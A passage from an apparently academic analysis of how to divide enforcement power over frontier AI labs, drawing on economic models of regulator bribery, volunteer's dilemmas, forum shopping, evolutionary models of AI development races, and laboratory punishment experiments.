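If the government instead gives each method to a different regulator, a regulator who finds the problem knows there is a 70% chance that the other has found it too. The lab gains nothing from one regulator's silence if the other reports, so the lab pays the bribe only when the other regulator has found nothing. The bribe is then worth $30 million on average, and a reward of the same amount is enough to match it. Each regulator earns that reward 70% of the time, so the expected cost is $21 million per regulator, or $42 million in total.

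No government pays its inspectors that much. But the same reasoning implies that an inspector on an ordinary salary can resist a larger bribe when a colleague elsewhere might expose the deal.

The main weakness, which Laffont himself identifies, is that the regulators may collude with each other. If they can agree on a joint price for their silence, the government pays as much as it would with a single regulator. The saving also disappears if each regulator learns what the other has found before deciding whether to take a bribe. This conflicts with the previous section, where two enforcers did better by coordinating their cases. Agencies that share their files early waste fewer cases, but they also make it easier for a lab to find out whom it needs to bribe. Having regulators supervise one another can make matters worse, because they can trade favours.

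The kind of overlap that helps also depends on whether the aim is to correct mistakes or prevent bribery. Three agencies that see the same evidence can't correct one another's mistakes. But in Laffont's model, for a given chance of finding the problem, two regulators are hardest to bribe separately when their evidence is identical, because each knows that the other could report it.

### Demands that add up

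Several enforcers can also demand too much between them. *Corruption* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1993) compares one official who sells all the permits a business needs with independent officials who each sell one. The independent officials charge more in total because each ignores how raising the price of one permit reduces sales of the others.

Suppose a lab's profit from releasing a model is equally likely to be anything between zero and $400 million, and officials who can veto the release don't know the figure. A single official who wants to collect as much as possible will demand $200 million. Half of all releases go ahead, so the official collects $100 million on average. If three officials each hold a veto and set their prices separately, each will demand $100 million. The total rises to $300 million, so only a quarter of releases go ahead and the three together collect $75 million on average.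 They end up with less because an official who raises the price keeps the whole increase but shares the loss from abandoned releases with the other two.

Bardhan (1997) likewise argues in *Corruption and Development* that centralised, "one-stop" corruption may collect more in total than decentralised corruption but do less damage to the economy.

Truck drivers in Indonesia faced this problem. Olken's *Corruption Lecture* describes trips with an average of 20 checkpoints, where police and soldiers typically took between $0.55 and $1.10. The officer mentioned a violation in only 24 of 5,387 transactions. After a peace agreement, the military withdrew from Aceh province and the number of checkpoints there fell. Officers at the remaining checkpoints in the neighbouring province charged more, but the increase was proportionally smaller than the fall in checkpoints, so trips became cheaper overall,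 as the theory predicts.

Honest officials can create the same problem by imposing conditions instead of taking bribes. One agency may want more biological testing, another a stronger security plan and a third a longer delay, and each demand may be reasonable on its own. *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, a study of Chinese public-private partnerships by Xiong, Wang and colleagues, found that contractors' compliance costs rose with the overlap between government bodies, though not linearly.

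Laffont disputes the conclusion that centralised regulation is better at limiting corruption, arguing that it takes officials' corruption as given and ignores how a government would respond. A government that divides power can exploit the lack of coordination between regulators, as in the bribery example, to keep officials honest at lower cost. His objection is persuasive where a government pays and monitors its officials well, but it doesn't address the problem of a lab facing incompatible conditions from three honest agencies.

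Fines from several enforcers can also add up to more than the harm done. If a violation causes $500 million of harm and three enforcers each fine the lab for the full amount, the lab pays $1.5 billion. Legislators can prevent this by banning double punishment or by adopting a set-off rule, under which each enforcer deducts what the lab has already paid to others.

The choice between a ban on double punishment and a set-off rule matters when enforcers disagree. Suppose one would fine a lab $20 million, another $500 million and a third $700 million. Without either rule, the lab pays $1.22 billion. Under a ban on double punishment, the lab will hurry to settle with the most lenient enforcer and pay $20 million, so a single captured agency can shield it from the rest. Under a set-off rule, it pays $700 million, whatever the order of the cases. Set-off therefore prevents a captured agency from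 shielding the lab, but it also lets the harshest enforcer determine the total, which is dangerous if that enforcer is mistaken or politically motivated.

Set-off doesn't solve the problem of several vetoes. Three suspension orders can run at the same time, but the lab must satisfy all three agencies before it can sell its model again. The agencies could appoint one agency to negotiate a single list of conditions, but they would give up some of their independence.

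Dividing power may make regulators' threats more credible. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, found that splitting power between two regulators can reduce both efficiency and the profit a firm makes from its private information. He argues that governments divide power anyway because they have a limited ability to keep promises. A lab can try to talk a single agency out of a threat the agency has already made. Two agencies that bargain separately will find it harder to agree on a new deal, so the lab has more reason to believe the original threat.

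### Waiting for someone else to act

When several agencies could bring the same case, each may leave the work to another. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this kind of situation as a game in which everyone benefits if at least one person acts, but only those who act bear the burden.

Suppose every enforcer sees a violation and gains if any of them punishes it, and bringing the case costs the one who brings it a fifth of that gain. A single enforcer will always act, since the gain exceeds the cost. With two or more, no enforcer can count on the others either to act or to wait. In Diekmann's solution, each acts with the probability that makes acting and waiting equally attractive. Acting always costs a fifth of the gain, while waiting loses the whole gain if all the others wait too, so the two are equal when the chance that all the others wait is one in five.

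With two enforcers, each therefore waits 20% of the time, and both wait 4% of the time. With three, each waits 45% of the time and nobody acts in 8.9% of cases. With five, each waits 67% of the time and nobody acts in 13.4%. In general, if *c* is the cost of acting as a share of the gain and *n* is the number of enforcers, the chance that nobody acts is

*c* ^ (*n* / (*n* − 1))

The chance that no enforcer acts falls quickly as sanctions become easier to impose. If the burden of acting is a twentieth of the gain, the chance is 0.25% with two enforcers and 2.4% with five. Enforcers waiting for each other to act is therefore more of a problem for contested fines, which are harder to impose, than for suspension orders.

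Waiting also changes how much extra enforcers protect against capture. The table below adds the earlier assumption that each enforcer has a 30% chance of capture, and that nobody knows which ones the labs have captured. It shows the chance that no enforcer acts on a violation.

| Enforcers | Costly to act (1/5 of the gain) | Costly, with capture | Cheap to act (1/20 of the gain) | Cheap, with capture |
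|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 9.0% | 0.25% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 13.4% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

A second enforcer makes a large difference when capture is possible. Each honest enforcer knows that the other may be captured, so it always acts rather than leaving the case to the other. A third enforcer is worth having if imposing sanctions places little burden on the enforcers. If the burden is heavy, the third adds almost nothing because all three begin to rely on one another, and five enforcers do worse than two.

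*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) also reaches mixed conclusions, using a model in which a political leader decides how many agencies should handle a task. Duplication can help when the agencies' aims differ from the leader's, but it helps less if even one agency has aims similar to the leader's. Collective action problems, in which each agency leaves the effort to the others, can make several agencies less effective than one. Duplication can also be unnecessary if the leader can take the task away from an agency. A legislature that can credibly threaten to remove a weak regulator's powers may therefore not need a second regulator.

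The dilemma has a simple remedy when one enforcer is clearly better placed to act. In *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018) ran a laboratory experiment in which one member of a group had to pay to punish someone who broke a norm. When everyone faced the same cost, people in larger groups were less willing to punish. When one member could punish at a lower cost, the group tended to leave the punishing to that person without discussing it. A law could create the same expectation by naming a lead enforcer and giving it the most staff. Others could then act if it missed a deadline.

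The formula may also exaggerate the problem, because people in experiments often volunteer more than it predicts. And it assumes that an enforcer benefits equally no matter who brings the case. But an elected attorney general may want the credit for suing a famous AI company, so the likelier problem may be several enforcers rushing to bring the same case.

Dividing the work can even increase effort if the agencies have different jobs. Laffont describes a model by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole in which one investigator looks for evidence on both sides of a decision. The government can base the investigator's reward only on the resulting decision, so an investigator who has found evidence for one side has no reason to look for evidence that would cancel it out. Two investigators, each responsible for one side, will both keep looking. An AI regulator could similarly have one office build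 the case for suspending a model and another build the case against.

### Choosing an enforcer

A lab that can choose among enforcers will usually look for the one least likely to punish it, a practice lawyers call forum shopping. The lab might move its headquarters, change the type of licence it holds or hire a different private regulator. Some American banks have done something similar by switching supervisors.

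If three enforcers would punish a violation 90%, 70% and 50% of the time, and all three can act independently, the lab faces a 98.5% chance of punishment. If the lab can choose one enforcer and exclude the others, the chance is 50%. A fourth enforcer can only raise the first figure and lower the second.

Letting a lab choose its enforcer also removes the protection against capture that comes from having several. With three enforcers and a 30% chance of capture for each, there is a 65.7% chance that the lab can choose a captured one, the same failure rate as when all three must agree to a sanction. The large, overlapping set of regulators that *Both eyes open* describes offers little protection in this case, because the company has to win over only one.

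If the power is divided, enforcers may compete for labs by punishing fewer violations. Suppose a lab gains $100 million by skipping its tests and faces a $1 billion penalty, so an enforcer has to punish more than 10% of violations to deter it. An agency funded by fees from the labs it oversees could attract more labs by punishing only 8%. Its rivals could respond by punishing 6%, even if every agency would prefer to be strict. This is a serious problem for proposals in which labs buy oversight from competing private regulators, unless the government checks the regulators' results and removes the lax ones.

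Letting companies choose their regulator may also help. Shleifer and Vishny's reasoning about permits leads to the opposite conclusion when any one of several officials can grant the same permit. An official who demands a bribe loses the customer to a colleague, so competition pushes the bribe towards zero. Similarly, a lab that can leave an abusive regulator is harder to extort. Some labs may prefer a strict regulator if its approval helps them win customers or buy insurance. But customers and insurers would need to tell strict regulators from lenient ones, which is difficult when the harms that regulators are supposed to prevent are rare.

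A legislature can limit forum shopping by basing jurisdiction on where people use a model instead of where its developer has its offices. A developer then has to leave the market to escape the enforcer. The legislature can also provide for a backup enforcer that can act when the chosen one does not. If the developer chooses an enforcer that punishes half of violations, and an independent backup punishes 70% of the violations the first leaves unpunished, the chance that a violation is punished rises from 50% to 85%.

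### When each effect matters most

A legislature deciding how to divide sanctioning power should first find out whether labs could choose their enforcer. If they could, the weakest enforcer would determine the result, and the others would add little, however good they were.

If labs cannot choose their enforcer, the choice between one enforcer and several depends partly on the resources needed to impose a sanction. When sanctions take a lot of resources, the main danger of having several enforcers is that each waits for the others to act, and duplicated work uses up scarce staff. One enforcer is best if capture is unlikely, and a lead enforcer with one backup is better if capture is a real risk. Laffont advised developing countries with few trained regulators to start with fairly centralised regulation, build up expertise and divide the power later. Most governments have few officials who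 understand frontier AI, so the advice may suit them too.

When sanctions are easy to impose, enforcers have little reason to wait for one another, and having several of them can protect strongly against capture by the labs. But a mistaken or politically motivated enforcer can also act easily, and several enforcers can pile demands on the same company. Wrongful and excessive punishment is then the main concern, unless the violation could cause a catastrophe.

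Extra enforcers reduce mistakes only if they gather or interpret evidence differently, and they reduce the risk of capture mainly if they depend on different people for money, appointments and careers. Three agencies that rely on the same evaluator and are lobbied by the same groups may add little protection, but they can still impose three sets of demands on developers and wait for one another to act.

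The best arrangement may also depend on the sanction, even for the same lab. Briefly delaying a release without need does far less harm than a catastrophe, which favours letting any one enforcer order a pause. Wrongly revoking a licence could destroy a company, and a government could use that power against its critics, so it makes sense to require the agreement of a majority of enforcers, and perhaps of a court as well.

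## Models of AI races with peer, institutional and corrupt punishers

The earlier examples treated a lab's gain from skipping its tests as a fixed sum. In a race, the gain depends on what the other labs do, because a lab that cuts corners may finish first and take most of the profit. Researchers have built mathematical models of such races with different kinds of punisher.

Most of these models use evolutionary game theory, which began in 1973 with a mathematical account of contests between animals, according to Han (2022) in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*. Each player follows a simple rule, such as always running safety tests, instead of calculating its best move. Now and then it compares its earnings with another player's, and the more the other player earns, the more likely it is to copy that player's rule. In a typical setting,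 a player has a 73% chance of copying one that earns 10 points more. Players also occasionally switch rules at random. The researchers then calculate what share of the time the population follows each rule. The rule that spreads is not always the one that would leave everyone best off.

### A race between safe and unsafe developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two developers racing to complete a set number of development steps, 100 in this example. Each round, a safe developer completes one step and spends 1 point on precautions, while an unsafe developer completes 1.5 steps and spends nothing on them. The two also share 4 points of income each round in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins 10,000 points, or they split the prize if they tie. An unsafe developer may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned.

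If the risk of disaster is 60%, the developers' average earnings per round are:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer earns | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe developer earns | 61 | 31 |

A developer earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, so unsafe conduct spreads. But each earns 51 points when both are safe and 31 when both are unsafe.

Suppose *s* is an unsafe developer's speed and *d* is the risk of disaster. When the prize is large, two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones if

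*d* > 1 − 1/*s*

but safe conduct spreads through the population only if

*d* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

With a speed of 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%, which creates three regions.

| Region | Risk of disaster | Conduct that spreads | Conduct that earns developers more overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation zone | Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Dilemma zone | 33% to 78% | Unsafe | Safe |
| Compliance zone | Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

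Han and colleagues conclude that a short race needs regulation only in the dilemma zone, but they measure welfare by the developers' average earnings. They found the same regions when a disaster harms every developer in the race, although counting harm to the public could change them. At a 20% risk, two unsafe developers average 62 points each, compared with 51 for two safe ones. If a disaster also did more than 53 points of harm to the public per developer, that advantage would disappear. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon might do far more harm than that, so the innovation zone is probably much smaller for the most dangerous systems.

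The 2019 model also includes a simple sanction. A developer that acts unsafely risks detection in each round and, if detected, loses that round's income. The sanction has little effect in a short race, because almost all of an unsafe developer's expected earnings come from the prize. In a race of a million steps, the regular income matters more than the prize, and a high enough chance of detection keeps unsafe conduct rare. A fine based on current revenue may therefore do little to deter a lab that believes it is close to a decisive lead.

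### Slowing the violator down

A more direct sanction in a race is to slow the violator. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) added a developer that is always safe and slows any rival that was unsafe in the previous round, which also slows the punisher. It might report the rival to the authorities or refuse to share research with it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) later compared this peer punishment with punishment by an outside institution, such as the European Union, which slows only the violator.

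The result depends largely on how much speed each side loses.

| Punishment | Safe developer's speed | Violator's speed | Who finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.5 | Violator, after 67 rounds |
| By a peer, at high cost | 0 | 0.5 | Violator, after 198 rounds |
| By a peer, at low cost | 0.7 | 0.5 | Safe developer |
| By an institution | 1 | 0.5 | Safe developer |

Punishment has some effect even when it stops the punisher completely. The violator still wins, but it waits three times as long for its prize. In a large population, punishers then have the advantage over unsafe developers when the risk is above about 60%, instead of 78%. Strong punishment can therefore improve safety even when it hurts the punisher as much as the violator.

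When all developers are safe, however, those willing to punish their peers earn no more than the rest, so their numbers can fall by chance. Unsafe developers then return, and the population cycles between safe and unsafe behaviour.

When a peer can punish with little loss to itself, the violator loses the race and unsafe conduct becomes much rarer in the dilemma zone. But developers also stop taking risks in much of the innovation zone, where risk-taking would have benefited the group. Punishment by an institution causes the same over-regulation. Cutting the violator's speed by 0.5 instead of 1 causes less over-regulation but also prevents less unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone.

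The institution in this model can punish every violation without any loss to itself, so the over-regulation is an expected result of unlimited sanctions. When punishing slows the punisher as much as the violator, innovation survives but much of the dilemma remains.

Developers can also help safe rivals go faster, perhaps by lending them staff or sharing knowledge. Han and colleagues found that these rewards never suppressed useful risk-taking but usually reduced unsafe conduct less than punishment did. They suggest using rewards when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and strong sanctions when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medical products.

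### Punishing only broken promises

A regulator that punishes all risk-taking needs to know which zone an industry is in. Han and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by letting developers choose whether to promise to be safe. The promise binds only if both developers make it, and developers are punished only for breaking it, so one that openly refuses to promise can take risks without punishment.

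When the risk of disaster is low, more developers openly refuse to promise safety, and punishers cannot stop them because they have broken no promise. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, most developers promise to be safe, keep their word and punish those that break theirs. At higher risks, developers are safe without needing a promise. These results hold whether peers or institutions do the punishing, and Han's overview shows the same contrast with blanket sanctions across a range of speeds and risks.

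Despite its obvious loophole, this sanction does better in the dilemma zone because a developer willing to promise doesn't stay safe when its rival refuses. If the risk is 60%, a refuser therefore earns 31 points a round instead of the 61 it could have earned against a safe rival. Two developers that keep their promises earn 51 each, minus a small deduction for making the agreement. A developer that promises and then cheats is punished with a loss of speed, though some cheats survive if the punishment is inefficient.

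Under this arrangement, a regulator has to establish what a lab promised and whether the lab did it, but doesn't have to estimate the danger, as it would with blanket sanctions. California's penalty for materially false statements about compliance works similarly.

However, refusal is unattractive because a second developer will then skip its precautions too, which is a poor outcome if a disaster would harm the public. The model's players also copy one another based on average earnings that already account for disasters, but if a catastrophe happened once in a thousand releases, real labs could watch a reckless rival succeed for years and conclude that refusing to promise was the better strategy.

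### A central punisher that takes bribes

None of these models includes a corrupt enforcer. *Corruption Drives the Emergence of Civil Society* (Abdallah, Sayed and colleagues, 2013) studied one in a more general setting. Groups of five were repeatedly drawn from a population of 100, and each member could contribute 1 point to a common project. The project tripled the contributions and divided the total equally among the participants, including those who contributed nothing.

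Peer punishers contribute to the project and pay to fine non-contributors themselves. Taxpayers also contribute, but pay 0.7 points in advance to a central authority that fines non-contributors for them. The authority also fines anyone who doesn't pay the tax, including peer punishers who have contributed to the project. With these fines and no corruption, taxpayers take over the population.

The researchers then added bribers, who contribute nothing and pay the authority 0.35 points not to punish them. The table shows the share of time the population spends on each strategy.

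| Strategy | Weak authority | Very strong authority |
|---|---|---|
| Punish non-contributors directly | 93% | 10% |
| Pay the tax and leave punishment to the authority | 1% | 35% |
| Contribute, but neither punish nor pay the tax | 1% | 3% |
| Bribe the authority | 1% | 19% |
| Contribute nothing and pay no bribe | 2% | 11% |
| Stay out of the project | 2% | 20% |

Contributors account for about 95% of the total under the weak authority and 49% under the strong one. Bribers pay 0.35 points regardless of the size of the fine, but the larger fine also falls on peer punishers, the only players willing to punish bribers. Any two players have about a 4% chance of landing in the same group, so once the fine exceeds about 17 points, a peer punisher's expected fine is higher than the tax even if there is only one taxpayer. Peer punishers then switch to paying the tax and leave punishment to the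 authority, which bribers have paid off.

The problem disappears when players can pay the tax and also punish others directly without being fined. These hybrid punishers make up about 95% of the population even when the authority is very strong. Some drift towards only paying the tax, which lets bribers return. Abdallah and colleagues therefore suggest that governments might penalise citizens who pay their taxes but avoid duties such as jury service.

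For AI, the model supports having backup enforcers more strongly than it supports having a weak regulator. A powerful agency can coexist with state prosecutors or rival labs that impose their own sanctions, as long as the law doesn't stop them from acting.

The model's assumptions favor peers over the central authority. It assumes that anyone can bribe the authority at a fixed price but nobody can bribe a peer, even though a lab could easily offer a rival a research partnership in return for silence. The authors also acknowledge that they left out a possible advantage of central punishment, since an authority that combines many people's views may make fewer mistakes about whom to punish.

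### Local enforcers, paid regulators and the press

*Combination of institutional incentives for cooperative governance of risky commons* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compares local institutions with a global one in a population that faces a shared danger if too few people cooperate. Local institutions worked better, and they did best when they used only rewards. A global institution that could adjust its incentives also did best with rewards, but it was still less effective than local ones.

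That is some support for dispersed power, but five labs selling to the same customers worldwide may already be as small a group as a "local" one in the model. Dividing those labs among national regulators would not create five separate communities. Rewards would also cost the enforcer more than effective threats.

Private regulators need a reason to enforce, and *Both eyes open* compares two ways for a government to pay them in a model of the AI race. A bounty for catching unsafe companies fails for much the same reason as letting enforcers keep the fines. If companies behave whenever their regulator is competent, a competent regulator catches nobody and earns no bounty. The alternative, a "vigilant incentive", pays regulators for their service but withholds the reward from those that fail to detect an unsafe company. This deters unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone, although some regulators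 still don't invest in doing the job well. The government must also eventually discover what a regulator missed, and that discovery may come too late if the first sign is a disaster.

Bad publicity can act as a sanction too. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) model users who can pay for careful reporting on whether an AI product is safe. If every user follows reports that are correct with probability *a*, a developer does better by being safe when

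(2*a* − 1) × *b* > *c*

where *b* is the developer's gain from each sale and *c* is the extra cost of safety. Reports that are right 90% of the time make safety worthwhile as long as it costs less than 80% of the gain from a sale. If they are right 60% of the time, the limit falls to 20%.

Once good reporting has made all products safe, users who trust every product do better than those who pay for reports, so developers can start neglecting safety again. Customers may also keep buying a useful model whose main danger is to other people, so publicity is likely to be a weaker sanction against catastrophic risks than against products that harm their own users.

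### Two firms that slow down together

In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive called for developers to pace frontier development, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* whether competitors could do so without a government. In their model, each of two firms can develop at any speed from zero to one and change its speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, *g*, below the firms' top speed. If the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, a disaster may strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits.

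A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*. Racing is an equilibrium when the disaster rate is low, and pacing is an equilibrium when it is high. The thresholds depend on how much racing increases profit growth. Fudenberg and Koh apply the model by summarising the danger of racing in one number, the effective disaster rate. The last column uses their example, in which *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5.

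| Effective disaster rate | Outcome | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Both firms race, and permanent pacing is not an equilibrium | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two thresholds | Racing and pacing are both equilibria | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing is an equilibrium, and constant racing is not | Above 1.0 |

The middle region resembles the five-lab example, in which the same labs could all comply or all violate. Suppose the disaster rate is 0.9. If the firms are level and keep pace with safety research, each expects a total payoff of 0.40 times its initial profit rate. If they race, each expects 0.345 times that rate. But if a firm with a small lead slows down until a racing rival catches up, it gets only 0.340 times that rate, so it will not slow down alone.

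The firms can sustain the slower pace by threatening to race forever if either speeds up. This peer sanction reduces the expected profits of both the violator and the punisher by about 14%. The threat is credible because, once one firm starts racing, the other does best by racing too. It also needs no court or agency. But carrying it out exposes everyone else to a greater risk of disaster, and the public has no say in the decision.

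Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all make pacing easier. Relying on competitors is most clearly inadequate when the danger seems modest to them. At a constant disaster rate of 0.4, both firms in the example race despite an approximately 86% chance of disaster within five periods. They care so little about distant profits that the extra growth is worth the risk. Threats between them cannot prevent this race, since neither would lose by carrying the threat out. To prevent it, an outside enforcer would have to change what the firms gain from racing.

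Secrecy also weakens the sanction. If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model, it can build a lead before its rival reacts. In this version of the example, pacing can survive a delay of at most 0.61 periods when the disaster rate is a constant 0.9, and 0.09 periods when it is 0.6. If a period were a year, those limits would be about seven months and one month, though nobody has estimated these values for real labs. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the delay. Such evaluators would strengthen the sanction even without the power to punish anyone.

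Retaliation works in this model because competition continues indefinitely. In the short race with a single large prize, Han and colleagues found that copying a rival's previous move did not improve safety, because the unsafe developer collected the prize before retaliation could make up for it. The same strategy did well in their much longer race. The value of peer sanctions may therefore depend on whether labs expect to compete for decades or believe that the first to reach some level of capability will win for good. If they believe the latter, an enforcer has to act before the violator reaches that level.

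### Court delays, unequal labs and politics

In the race models, punishment slows a violator almost immediately. Suppose that the violator keeps its speed of 1.5 during a court case and drops to 0.5 only after losing the case. A safe rival needs 100 rounds to finish, so if the case takes more than 50 rounds, the violator still wins the race. A suspension that applies during the case avoids this problem, but it stops a lab that may turn out to be innocent. None of the race models includes an enforcer that wrongly punishes a safe developer.

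The model also assumes that all developers have the same abilities and the same power to slow one another. In practice, a small lab might do the market leader little harm by no longer sharing its research, while the leader could cripple the small lab by cutting off access to its models. Han and colleagues mention that a developer might slow a competitor for selfish reasons, even through a cyberattack, but they consider only safe developers that punish unsafe ones. Real labs would profit from a rival's suspension whether or not the rival had broken a rule.

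The evolutionary models usually have 100 players, so one player's decision barely affects the rest, while Fudenberg and Koh's model has two firms. The number of frontier AI developers falls in between. With five labs, a threat to resume racing is harder to maintain than with two, because each lab must monitor four others and one secret violation could end the agreement for all of them.

The models largely leave out politics. The institutional punisher has no budget to defend and no elected officials above it, and it always slows a violator, even one that its government considers important to national security. If it held back, the violator would keep its speed of 1.5 and win the race, as it would with no institution.

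## Laboratory experiments on who gets the power to punish

Real people, unlike the simulated players in the race models, punish out of anger, retaliate against those who punish them and leave unpleasant jobs to others. Economists study how much these habits matter by paying volunteers to play games in which some or all of them can take money from one another.

### One round of a public goods game

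Most of these experiments use a public goods game, which works like the common project in the previous section's corruption model. In the version described in *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, four players each receive 20 units of money and choose how many to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, including anyone who gave nothing.

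If all four players give their 20 units, each ends up with 32. If one gives nothing while the others give everything, the free-rider ends up with 44 and the others with 24 each. A player gets back only 0.4 of each unit they give, so a selfish player gives nothing. If all four are selfish, each keeps the original 20. AI labs are in a similar position if they all benefit from public trust in AI but each would rather let its rivals pay for the safety tests.

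Researchers add punishment as a second stage, in which players see what everyone gave and can spend their own money to reduce someone else's. Often, each unit spent costs the target three. The free-rider in the example gained 12 units by giving nothing, so one player can cancel that gain by spending 4. But if all three of the others each spend 4 without consulting one another, the free-rider loses 36.

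| What happens | Free-rider has | Others have | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives 20 | No free-rider | 32 each | 128 |
| One gives nothing, nobody punishes | 44 | 24 each | 116 |
| One gives nothing, one player punishes | 32 | 20 for the punisher, 24 for each of the other two | 100 |
| One gives nothing, all three punish | 8 | 20 each | 68 |
| Nobody gives anything | 20 each | | 80 |

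With three uncoordinated punishers, the group ends up with less than if nobody had contributed. Punishment can therefore raise contributions and still leave everyone poorer, unless it changes behaviour for long enough that the gains from higher contributions exceed the losses from punishment. The money the target loses goes to no one, so punishment in these games is more like a suspension order than a fine.

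### When everyone can punish

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed in 2000 that people will pay to punish free-riders, which a purely selfish player would never do. *Promoting Cooperation* (Nosenzo and Sefton, 2014) reports that players in that experiment contributed an average of about 25% of their money without punishment and 67% with it. Contributions rose both in groups that stayed together and in groups that changed every round. Fehr and Gächter's follow-up in 2002 also moved people between groups, so a punisher could not expect to benefit if the target later contributed more. Many paid to punish anyway, and contributions rose again.

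These early games gave targets little chance to retaliate. Nikos Nikiforakis (2008) added a stage in which players could punish whoever had just punished them, and they did so in response to about a quarter of punishments. Cooperative players then became less willing to punish free-riders, and cooperation broke down. An AI developer that penalised a rival would also risk retaliation, particularly if it depended on that rival for cloud computing or security warnings.

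Some players also punish people who contribute more than average, perhaps from spite or in revenge for earlier punishment. Groups can even enforce harmful rules. *Peer Punishment Promotes Enforcement of Bad Social Norms* found that players used punishment to enforce contributions even in a game where contributing was inefficient for the group. Labs with a shared interest in weak rules could similarly stop cooperating with one that published an embarrassing assessment of its own model, so punishment among rivals doesn't show that they are punishing the right conduct.

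### One punisher instead of many

When only one player can punish, three people cannot all punish the same free-rider, and that player cannot leave the job to someone else. O'Gorman, Henrich and van Vugt (2009), in *Constraining free-riding in public goods games*, tested this arrangement on 136 students at the University of Kent. The students played in groups of four that changed every round. They played six rounds without punishment, then six more in which either everyone, one randomly chosen member or nobody could punish. Each unit spent on punishment took three units from the target.

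One punisher raised contributions about as much as four did. Single punishers used 57% of their opportunities to punish, compared with 39% when everyone could punish, which is consistent with the volunteer's dilemma. Players with one punisher earned about 6 units more per round than players in groups where everyone could punish, but about 5.5 units less than players in groups without punishment. Contributions in the groups without punishment were falling every round, so O'Gorman and colleagues expect that punishment would have raised earnings in a longer game.

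Nosenzo and Sefton got a very different result. They put 150 volunteers into groups of three that stayed together for ten rounds, and gave each group 24 tokens a round that its members could keep or use in the second stage. In some groups, each player controlled eight of these tokens. In others, one randomly chosen member, the monitor, controlled all 24 for the whole game. The total capacity to punish was the same in both, and only its distribution differed.

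Players contributed 43% of their money without punishment, 89% when everyone could punish and 55% when only the monitor could. The difference between 55% and 43% was not statistically significant. Rewards had little effect, with players contributing 45% when everyone could give them and 56% when only the monitor could.

Four of the ten groups with a punishing monitor cooperated about as well as groups in which everyone could punish, and the other six did about as badly as groups without punishment. Some monitors kept the tokens for themselves, while others punished erratically. Monitors stood to gain from punishing well, since they would earn 192 points in a round where everyone contributed fully and nobody needed punishing, but 132 in one where nobody contributed. Monitors also punished generous players more often than peers did, and those players responded by giving less. Nosenzo and Sefton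 suggest that monitors felt free to do this because nobody could punish them in return.

The two experiments may have produced different results because a bad punisher stayed in the job longer in one than in the other. O'Gorman and colleagues drew a new punisher every round, so one who refused to punish affected only that round. In another experiment with a permanent monitor, by Carpenter and colleagues (2012), contributions were also higher under shared power, at 56% when everyone could punish and 33% when only the monitor could. A single enforcer with a fixed term, whom the legislature can replace, therefore has an advantage over one who is hard to remove.

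### Who chose the punisher

Nobody had chosen the monitors in those experiments. Baldassarri and Grossman (2011), in *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, compared elected monitors with randomly chosen ones among 1,543 members of 50 farming cooperatives in Uganda. The monitor could punish but neither contributed to the fund nor received a share of it, so this arrangement is closer to a public regulator than most. Farmers responded more strongly to a monitor they had elected. In a related article, Grossman and Baldassarri (2012) report that farmers who elected their leaders contributed more than those whose leaders were picked by lottery.

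An election may help because people regard an elected punisher as legitimate and obey, or simply because they elect someone who does the job better. *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment that helps to separate these explanations, although it involved no elections. In Maastricht, 350 students played in groups of five for 20 rounds. Each player began with a punishment power of 1, so each unit spent on punishment took one unit from the target. In some groups, players could give any part of their power to others. A player who received one full unit of power had a power of 2 and could take away two units for each unit spent.

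Contributions fell steadily when players could not transfer their power to punish, but rose slightly when they could. Most players who gave power away rarely punished others, and they tended to give it to people who had contributed well and punished free-riders. Contributions also rose when one player became more powerful, before that player had punished anyone. The most powerful players earned less than their group's average, so they were not motivated by money.

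Gross and colleagues then matched each of these groups with a new one and imposed the same transfers of power on it, round by round. Power was just as concentrated in the new groups, but their members had no say in who held it. Their contributions fell and did not differ significantly from those in groups where power stayed equal, so concentrated power alone was not enough to sustain contributions. But copying the transfers could give power to a free-rider, so the comparison doesn't show whether contributions fell because players resented an imposed punisher or because they got a worse one.

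Giving power to the right member apparently mattered more than being free to choose who got it. Contributions fell in 10 of the 27 groups that could choose, even though their members at first gave away about as much power as members of the successful groups. The successful groups were much better at putting their most reliable punisher in charge.

Hamman, Weber and Woon, in *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, reach a similar conclusion about leaders who set contributions directly instead of punishing people. Groups elected leaders who made everyone contribute fully, and replaced leaders who did not. But in some groups, a bare majority elected a leader who exploited the other players. An industry board elected by the labs could exploit a small competitor in the same way.

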